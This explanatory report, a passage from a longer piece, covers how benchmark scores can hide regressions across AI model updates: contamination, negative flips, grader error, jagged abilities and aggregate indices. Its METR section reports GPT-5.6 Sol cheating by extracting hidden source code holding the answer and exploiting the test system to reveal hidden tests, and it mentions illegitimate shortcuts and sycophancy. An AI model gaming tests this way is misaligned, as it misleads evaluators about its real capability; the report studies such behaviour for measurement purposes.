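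OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. This is strong evidence that all three had seen part of the benchmark, but it does not show how many points each gained as a result.

If benchmark answers leak into a model's training data, they can hide a regression. Suppose the old version of a model scores 80% on every part of a benchmark, and the new version is trained on data that includes the answers to a tenth of the questions. If the new version gets all of those right but drops to 77.8% on the rest, its overall score is still 80%. Keeping questions private reduces this risk if the developer cannot see them. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

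### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate comes from over 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

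METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted code that exploited the test system to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours.

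Excluding them gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The interval around the first figure does not come close to 270 hours, because it accounts for chance in the results but not for disagreement about what counts as success.

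The right rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats depends partly on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants working software has no use for a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its capability. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

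The rule for scoring cheating also matters when a developer compares two versions of a model. An update that makes the model cheat more often, without changing its programming ability, would look like a regression under METR's usual rule and like an improvement if cheating counted as success. METR thinks the wording of the prompt and task can also affect the cheating rate.

### Graders for answers without a key

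Tone, tact and good judgement have no answer key, so a person or another model has to grade them. Human graders can notice problems that nobody told them to look for, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI also uses trained reviewers for GDPval, a set of professional tasks that experts write privately, and describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

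People also have their own preferences, including for answers that agree with them, and they often disagree with each other. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers named low-coverage tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%, even though both could inspect the same code and tests. Graders deciding whether a reply is warm or patronising have less evidence to work from and will probably disagree more.

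A model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes do not average out if they mostly go in the same direction. Suppose a grader flags 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10% of the tested model's answers are sycophantic, the grader flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17% of all answers. If the true rate doubles to 20%, the flagged rate rises only to 24%.

Testers can correct for this if people have checked a sample of the grades. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divide the result by the difference between the grader's hit rate and its false-alarm rate: (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more formal method by Feng and colleagues that uses an imperfect AI judge to show that a failure rate is below a set limit.

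The correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same, and an update to the model can change them. If the new version writes more warmly and the grader now wrongly flags 15% of its acceptable answers, the reported rate rises from 17% to 21.5% with no increase in sycophancy. Testers therefore need to have a sample of each version's grades checked, preferably by people who don't know which version wrote each answer.

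Adding graders is not a substitute for adding questions. Five grades for each of 100 answers are not 500 independent results, because each set of five grades is for the same answer. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of error of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

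## What average scores hide when two versions are compared

An update can raise a model's score and still cause negative flips. Suppose the old version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the new version loses 8 of those but gains 10 others:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

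The 8 lost questions are negative flips, and the 10 gained ones are positive flips. If N is the number of questions, L the number lost and G the number gained, then:

- change in score = (G − L)/N = (10 − 8)/100 = 2 points
- churn = (G + L)/N = (10 + 8)/100 = 18%
- negative flip rate = L/(questions the old version got right) = 8/80 = 10%

Some researchers divide the negative flips by all N questions instead, which gives 8%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

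The two scores alone put only loose limits on churn. The new version gets 18 questions wrong, and the old version could have answered anywhere from none to all 18 of them correctly, so churn could be anywhere from 2% to 38%.

### Flips without any improvement

The negative flip rate comes from research on programs that label photographs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two neural networks that had the same design and training images and differed only in their random initial weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their labels differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences were evenly split, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the images and correct errors on another 5%, leaving the average score unchanged.

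Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same effect in BERT, an early language model. When they retrained it for the same task with a different random seed, between 2.3% and 4.2% of all answers on four tasks went from right to wrong (negative flips). A larger version of BERT scored 0.35 points higher at recognising questions with the same meaning. For every 10,000 questions, it corrected about 317 of the smaller version's errors but got about 282 (2.8%) wrong that the smaller version had got right. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), up to three in ten of a new model's errors were on items that the old model had got right.

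A count of flips after an update therefore includes some that any retraining would have caused. Yan and colleagues compare the count with the number of flips expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. In the example above, the old version is right 80% of the time and the new one is wrong 18% of the time, so unrelated mistakes would produce about 14 negative flips (0.80 × 0.18 × 100). The actual number, 8, is 56% of that. This percentage also makes it easier to compare updates that differ in accuracy.

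### Flips in recent open models

Sheng and Lu counted flips in five updates between models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They also included the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, where the old model was much weaker and had few correct answers to lose. Each version answered every question once, at temperature 0. The table shows the five main updates on MMLU-Pro and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Lost" is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong.

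| Update | MMLU-Pro score | MMLU-Pro lost | GSM8K score | GSM8K lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, the updates lost a similar share of the old versions' correct answers whether the score fell slightly or rose by 14 points. Luck probably contributed, because the models had to choose an option without writing out their reasoning, and the old versions got only 28 to 42% right. A new version is not especially likely to repeat an old version's lucky guess. On GPQA, a science test where scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, the updates lost between 29% and 47% of the old correct answers.

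Lucky guesses are a less likely explanation on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems that require a worked answer. Mistral 0.3 scored 1.8 points higher there than Mistral 0.2, but it failed 248 of the 449 problems Mistral 0.2 had solved.

### Why no signal forecasts flips everywhere

The new version's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions, and was usually sufficient on GSM8K. But on MMLU-Pro, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a flip as riskier than an unflipped answer) fell from over 0.8 to about 0.6 when the old answers were not known to be right.

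Low confidence helps to find Qwen3's errors, but most of those errors were not negative flips. Qwen3 got about 1,690 of the 3,000 questions wrong, and only 365 of these were negative flips, because Qwen2.5 had already got the other 1,330 or so wrong.

A business that still has the old version can compare the two versions directly, but their answers can differ because a right answer became wrong, a wrong answer became right, or one wrong answer replaced another. The distance between the two versions' probabilities for the answer options had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77 over all MMLU-Pro questions, which was better than confidence but still far from reliable.

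Other comparisons between versions added useful information more often on MATH and the two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. One of these, likelihood drift, is the difference between the two versions' average log probability per token for the new version's answer. Another, token KL, compares the two versions' probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each step. When Sheng and Lu added likelihood drift to confidence on MATH, the AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.08 for three updates and hardly changed for the other two. On HumanEval, it rose by 0.22 for the Gemma update and fell by 0.11 for the Mistral one. Each update had only 10 to 17 flips on HumanEval, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

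Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer matters. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so the model's confidence in it contains most of the useful information, whereas a program can be fluent and highly probable throughout but fail because of one line. They present this as a hypothesis, and it does not explain why the same signal helps with one update and hurts with another on the same benchmark. Combining several signals rarely worked better than using the best one.

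Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This corrects an answer if only the old version is right, but introduces an error if only the new version is right. In three trials with signals that compare the two versions, the score fell by 0.3 points on GSM8K, stayed the same on MBPP and rose by 1.8 points on HumanEval. The HumanEval gain is about three problems, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results.

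### Asking each question ten times

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compares Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, divided equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. To separate real changes from chance flips, Cacioli collected ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7.

Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For each question,

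RCI = (p₂ − p₁)/S

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, and S is the standard error of the difference. To find S, Cacioli first calculates each version's measurement error, SD × √(1 − r). SD is the spread of p across questions, and r is the reliability estimated from how well random halves of the ten answers agree. S is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For Llama, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so S was 0.085. A change counts as reliable if the RCI is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which for Llama means a change in p of more than 0.167. Two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten are enough.

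Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5, but while it reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions, it reliably got worse on 12.7%. Sheng and Lu found similar results for the same update, with negative flips on 12.2% of all their MMLU-Pro questions. Most of Cacioli's questions (52% of the benchmark for Llama and 67% for Qwen) showed no change because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong.

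Llama 3.1 improved overall but got worse at physics, with about two improvements for every three deteriorations. Qwen3 got worse at law, with four improvements for every five deteriorations. Both gained in the other three subjects.

### How well the ten-answer results hold up

The paper gives inconsistent counts for Llama. In one place it reports that 321 questions improved and 270 deteriorated, a total of 591, but elsewhere it gives the total as 426. The higher figure is more plausible, because Cacioli also reports that 56.4% of the 952 questions that could change, or 537, moved by at least 0.2. All 537 should count as reliable changes under the 0.167 threshold, and that is already more than 426.

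The test against chance also proves less than Cacioli claims. Cacioli randomly swapped the old and new labels 1,000 times and counted the improvements and deteriorations each time. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of these counts (299), but its 254 deteriorations did not. Cacioli concludes that the deteriorations could be due to chance.

However, swapping the version labels on a question turns an improvement into a deterioration of the same size without changing how many questions moved, so the test can show only whether more questions improved than deteriorated. Qwen's limit of 299 is about the limit one would get by tossing a coin for each of its 560 changed questions. Llama's limit of 229 matches 426 coin tosses, but Cacioli compares it with counts of improvements and deteriorations that add up to 591. For 591 changes the limit would be about 315. Llama's improvements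 would only just exceed that, and its deteriorations would not.

The size of the changes is better evidence that they are real. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers would differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. The threshold is therefore too lenient for such questions, although Cacioli reports finding even more reliable change after allowing for difficulty. A difference of five or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so chance would account for at most about 40 of Llama's 952 questions. Even by the lower count, at least 213 questions changed by that much.

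Regression to the mean explains part of the pattern. Some questions looked easy because the old version happened to do well in its ten attempts, and the new version will tend to do worse on them. Scores also cannot improve on questions that the old version always got right. Of the 187 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli argues that this cannot explain why Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model that starts out unusually strong in a subject has more room to decline there.

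For Llama, Cacioli also checked how well a single answer at temperature 0 detects these changes. This method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) had not changed reliably. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had. Cacioli writes in the abstract that single answers "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items", but 83 is only about 5% of the unchanged questions. Both error rates also depend on the lower of the paper's two counts. Some of the missed changes may not matter to someone who uses temperature 0, because a model whose chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60% will probably still give that answer, but the fall could matter to other users. Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question, which is a small amount of extra work compared with the harm of missing such a change.

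### Training a new version to keep old answers

A useful method for reducing negative flips has to preserve the old model's correct answers without preserving its mistakes. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old network's outputs, and weighted the penalty six times as heavily on images that the old network had labelled correctly. This reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of all images, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version reduced flips further, to 1.7%, but running 16 networks is too expensive for most products.

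Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, developed a method for language models that a company has adapted to a particular task. The company keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights. When the base model changes, it has to train a new adapter. MUSCLE does this in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary adapter for the old base model and another for the new one.
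2. Copy the new adapter and continue training it on the same task.
3. At each token, check whether the copy's top prediction is correct. If it is, move the copy's probabilities towards those of the new version. If it is wrong, move them towards those of the old version.

The finished adapter runs on the new base model alone, so the company does not have to keep the old one in memory. The method also encourages the new version to repeat the old one's wrong answers when it cannot improve on them, because people may have learned to work around familiar mistakes.

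The best result was for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions, a reduction of about 40%. But the extra training also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind. As a share of the number expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, which is Yan and colleagues' measure, flips fell from 52% to 41%, a reduction of only 21%. About half of the 40% reduction therefore comes from higher accuracy, which is valuable but is not evidence of better compatibility.

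MUSCLE worked less well when the two versions differed greatly in ability. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on HellaSwag rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of GSM8K problems, and training its successor partly on its outputs lowered the successor's score from 30.0% to 27.0%. MUSCLE also requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens, and Echterhoff and colleagues tested it on one task at a time. Using it on a general-purpose chatbot would require examples of everything users want to preserve.

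Later research has extended the idea to other kinds of update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that learn new categories. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits the loss of correct answers when a model that works with images learns to decline unanswerable questions. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures which searches get worse when a developer replaces the component that finds documents for a model. It also describes a method by Schumann and colleagues that reduces flips by interpolating between the old and new weights.

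### What is known about larger commercial models

Flip rates from small open models don't necessarily apply to the leading commercial ones. A model that gets 95% of a benchmark right can have negative flips on at most 5% of the questions, because every negative flip is an error. Negative flips can be more common on harder benchmarks, where models make more errors.

Sheng and Lu used open models because their signals require access to values inside the model. Counting flips requires only the model's answers, so anyone who can pay for enough requests could do it for a commercial model. Most published comparisons still report only averages for whole benchmarks or groups of tasks.

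Some newer versions do much worse than older ones on particular tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) uses 33 tasks to test whether agents preserve exact details, such as a long web address, as they work. The score for keeping such text intact fell from 0.80 for GPT-5 to 0.47 for GPT-5.1. In another task, the agent had to wait before sending more requests to a service. GPT-4o succeeded 80% of the time, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did, because they kept retrying and used up their quota. *GhostShell* (2025), a test of robot commands, gives Claude Sonnet 4 an average score of 0.83 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, only 0.73. Sonnet 4 got full marks for turning a robot's head right and then its body left, while every other model scored below 0.35.

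An overall gain can also hide a decline on one kind of task. In *AutoLab* (2026), a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 Pro did better overall than its predecessor but worse at programming graphics chips. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse overall than its own predecessor. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was less accurate than Opus 4.7 on the paper's science questions and took more illegitimate shortcuts, while successive GPT and Gemini versions improved on both measures.

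Researchers are more likely to single out a decline because it is surprising, so these cases do not show how often updates cause declines. Broader comparisons are more favourable to new models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), later generations could solve a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks. *Claw-Eval* (2026) found that new versions of Claude, GPT and GLM all scored higher than their predecessors on its general tasks.

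*Claw-Eval* also shows why counting flips in these models would require repeated attempts at each task. The share of tasks with both passes and failures across three attempts rose from 10.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 16.1% for Opus 4.8.

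## Why uneven abilities resist a single score

An average score across tasks can hide losses on some of them, just as an average across questions can. These losses are harder to notice when a system's abilities are jagged, meaning that it does well on one task and badly on another that people see as similar.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found this pattern in a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that appeared similar. The consultants apparently could not always tell where the AI was weak, since they could have ignored it there if they had known. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because 2023 models were much weaker than today's.

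### Measuring jaggedness with new games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models play 40,412 matches across 50 two-player betting games with cards. A program generated the rules, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the games in training. The team described each game by five features, including the number of situations that can arise, the value of private information and how much the best move depends on what happens later.

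For each model, a smooth function predicts its strength in a game from these features, using its results in the other 49 games. Local jaggedness is the standard deviation of the prediction errors, after subtracting the part due to the limited number of matches. Its unit is how much a game's payoffs vary when the players move at random. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, was also the most jagged, at 0.35. Qwen 3.5 had 0.17, and the leading models of April 2026 had between 0.08 and 0.12. The figures for three models added in September are less precise, because they played only one opponent in most games.

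A model's strength can also change gradually from one kind of game to another. GPT-6 Astra came first overall, but in the easiest third of the games it was slightly below average (−0.03 chips per game), while Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored +0.16. In the hardest third, Astra led with +1.29 and Gemma scored −0.12. The gap in the easy games could be chance, but the gap in the hard games is much too large to be chance.

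Shadarevian and colleagues measured the overall unevenness by dividing the variance in a model's strength from game to game by the variance in average strength between models. The ratio was 0.34 (95% interval: 0.20 to 0.54) after correction for noise, which made up about half of the raw variation between games. Llama's heavy losses inflate the differences between models, and without Llama the ratio is 0.65. At that ratio, the choice of game would matter nearly as much as the choice of model, but the estimate is uncertain (interval: 0.14 to 1.31).

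These results also depend on the five features used to describe the games. Two games that match on all five may differ in some way that nobody measured, and a better description might make the same model's performance look smoother.

A model can have an almost perfect average score and still fail on particular inputs. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks to predict the next item in an artificial sequence. The correct probabilities depended on a hidden switch that some items turned on and others turned off. The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit set in advance. But on some specially constructed sequences, their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, as much as if they had the switch in the wrong position. Because the task is tiny, the experiment shows that such failures can occur despite a low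 average error, but not how common this is in language models.

### When users cannot see the weak spots

Gans treats jaggedness as an information problem. Users may know how good a model is on average but not how good it is at the task in front of them. He compares the model to a bridge. The pylons are the tasks the model can do, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. A person who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe might trust the 5-metre average and cross when they should refuse.

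In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line and the model knows the right answers at random points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between two known points, it makes the best estimate it can:

- At a fraction *t* of the way across a gap of length X, the expected squared error is X*t*(1 − *t*). It is zero at the ends, largest in the middle and X/6 on average.
- The average gap has length 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks.
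- The average error that users experience is therefore (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest.

Using an answer is worth 1 minus its expected squared error divided by *q*, where *q* is large if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Someone who has to trust every answer should use the model only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ), the model's average expected squared error. At exactly that value, they gain nothing on average. By Gans's formula, someone who can see how uncertain each answer is and ignores those not worth using would gain about 0.34 per task from a model of the same average quality.

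Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the user still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise. However, the result depends on his assumption that a larger model acquires new knowledge in random places. A developer who found the weak spots and trained on them could do better. For example, spacing the original pylons evenly would reduce the average span the user is on from 6.8 to 5 metres without adding any pylons.

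The model is a theory without data, and it leaves out regressions. It assumes that growth only adds known points, so no task ever gets worse, whereas real updates cause negative flips, in which the new version gets wrong what the old one got right. An update can also change where the AI is weak. Users who had learned when to trust the old version would then have to learn again, even if the new version is better on average.

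### Choosing the weights

Anyone who combines several abilities into one score has to decide how much each counts. Suppose two models have these invented scores:

| | Coding | Writing | Maths | Equal weights | Writing 70%, others 15% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 80 | 60 | 66.7 | 74 |
| Model B | 80 | 65 | 70 | 71.7 | 68 |

With equal weights, B is 5 points ahead. A is the better choice for a user who mostly writes, since it leads by 6 points when writing counts for 70%. If coding and maths split the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever writing counts for more than half.

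If A is the old version of a product and B is the new one, the developer can truthfully announce a 5-point improvement even though the writing score fell by 15 points. Whether the product got better depends on what it is for, so more precise measurement would not settle the question.

An average has weights even if nobody chooses them. Suppose the developer adds a second coding test, and each model scores the same on it as it did on the first. Coding now counts for half the average, and B's lead grows from 5 points to 8.75, though neither model has changed.

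### Why rankings do not avoid the choice

Counting only which model does better on each task may seem fairer, since a point in coding then never has to equal a point in writing. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and three models, X, Y and Z:

| Place | On three of the tasks | On the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y |
| Second | Y | Z |
| Third | Z | X |

If only models X and Y are compared, X has the better average rank across tasks, 1.4 against Y's 1.6. When Z joins, X's average worsens to 1.8 and Y's stays at 1.6, so Y now leads, even though Z comes last overall and neither X nor Y has changed.

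This could not have happened if all five tasks had ranked X above Y. But tasks that always produce the same ranking add little information, and benchmarks include many tasks in order to measure different things. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and Hardt (2024) analysed this as a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank the models, the more easily an irrelevant change can alter the overall ranking.

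Zhang and Hardt based their analysis on a theorem about voting that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. With at least two voters and three models, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
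- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two, whatever they think of Z.

Ranking models by their average place breaks the third condition, because adding one model can reverse the order of two others. Majority voting on each pair of models meets all three conditions, but it can produce a cycle in which each model loses to another. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle in a test of formal logic, with accuracy, speed and brevity each counting as one vote. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When they ranked models by average place instead, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

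Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must work for every possible set of rankings. Real rankings often have more structure, so an overall ranking need not be arbitrary. For example, it may be possible to order the models from small and fast to large and accurate so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority voting then gives a consistent result. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found this structure in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them (41%).

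The theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings. An ordinary average of scores keeps X and Y in the same order when Z is added, because their scores do not change. But someone must still choose the weights by deciding how many points in coding are worth one in writing.

### The case for one number

The weights matter much less if the same models tend to do well on everything. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks and 0.68 for pairs from different fields, such as coding and maths. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to this kind of correlation between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities.

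Epoch uses this agreement to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. It borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

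| Model's ability | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from published and in-house results. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. An earlier version, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks with only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. It still explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Combining many tests therefore seems to capture something that most single tests measure less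 well.

The betting games also support a single ranking, at least within one field. The overall ranking from the 50 games correlated at 0.96 with results in ten new betting games. For six games of other kinds, including a board game and a negotiation, the correlation was 0.95 when the results were pooled and between 0.66 and 0.88 for individual games. The strongest models can stay ahead in most similar games even if a model's advantage changes sharply from one to the next.

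### What the index leaves unexplained

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained 81% of the variation between models on average, and on those with more than 25 it explained 71%. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, but some follows a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software in SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

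Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the differences between models. One general component accounted for about half the variance. A second, borderline significant component separated models good at using tools from those good at images and maths. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce. Epoch filled in missing scores using similar benchmark results, which may have made the data look more uniform than they are.

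The large general component could have at least two causes. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent world. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 wrote poorly because the company had put most of its effort into other abilities, which also fits that world. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) argues mathematically that a fixed training budget forces such trade-offs unless the abilities support each other, but it has no data.

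The correlations also come from models of very different ages. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlation. But people deciding on an update are comparing two versions that may be only months apart.

Suppose each test score is the sum of a general ability, with a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and a strength specific to that test, with a standard deviation of 6. Any two tests then have a correlation of 10²/(10² + 6²) = 0.74, close to Epoch's figure. If an update raises general ability by 4 points, and the new version's specific strengths are unrelated to the old version's, each test has about a 32% chance of a lower score. If the update mostly preserves those strengths, with a correlation of 0.75 between versions, the chance is still about 17%. The mixed results of Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro are consistent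 with this calculation.

The index still involves a choice of weights. Epoch chooses the benchmarks, and its statistical method gives more weight to those most informative about general ability, regardless of what a particular user needs. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very good in their field. A model's index can also shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models, which is a mild form of the instability that Z caused among X and Y.

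### Profiles of several abilities

A profile reports several abilities separately, so a loss in one remains visible when another improves. Epoch AI has taken a step towards this by scoring software engineering and maths separately, according to its *Overview*.

Another kind of profile compares each of a model's abilities with the level a task requires. Suppose reviewing a contract requires level 4 in legal knowledge and level 3 in handling long documents. A model with levels 5 and 2 has the same average as the task, 3.5, but will probably miss clauses because it cannot keep track of the document. Comparing the abilities separately predicts this failure, which the averages would hide.

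Shadarevian and colleagues tried a version of this with their games. For Gemma, each standard deviation increase in the importance of private information was associated with a gain of 0.19 chips per game. Eleven of the 60 such relationships between a model and a feature were significant after correction for multiple tests. But for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, the five features together explained only about a third of the variation between games. The rest was partly noise and partly local jaggedness that a profile of known demands cannot predict.

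The scores in a profile are also less precise than an overall average. A score of 80% on 2,000 questions has a standard error of 0.9 points, but if the questions are divided equally among five abilities, each ability's score has a standard error of 2 points. Checking five scores instead of one makes false alarms more likely. Profiles raise the problem of construct validity too, because each label, such as "reasoning", has to describe what its questions measure.

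### Which decisions each can support

A single index is enough to judge how fast AI is improving overall, or to shortlist from dozens of models. In both cases large differences matter most, and someone who needs a model for many kinds of work has no obvious reason to favour one ability. Small differences are less useful. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warned that overall scores contain substantial measurement noise.

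Readers need a profile to choose between models with similar indexes, or to decide whether an update suits a particular group of users. A publisher can apply its own weights to scores for writing, translation and factual accuracy, and then check whether other reasonable weights would change its choice. A developer with many kinds of customers can set a minimum for each ability, like the separate limits that Chishti and colleagues propose for groups of tests.

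A company that uses an AI model for one narrow task needs results on that task, because even a detailed profile can miss a weak spot between two similar tasks. For a doctor or lawyer with a single question, the AI's success rate on similar questions is only an average. Gans's model suggests that they would benefit most from a reliable sign of how uncertain the AI's answer is. Without one, they have to check the answer themselves, and the AI is worth using only if checking takes less effort than doing the work without it.

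## Experiments with small changes to prompts, numerical precision and software

Researchers can isolate the effect of a small change by keeping a model's training fixed and varying one thing at a time, such as the punctuation of a prompt or the number of chips that run the model. Such changes can alter most of a model's long answers, though they often affect its average score much less.

### How a tiny difference grows

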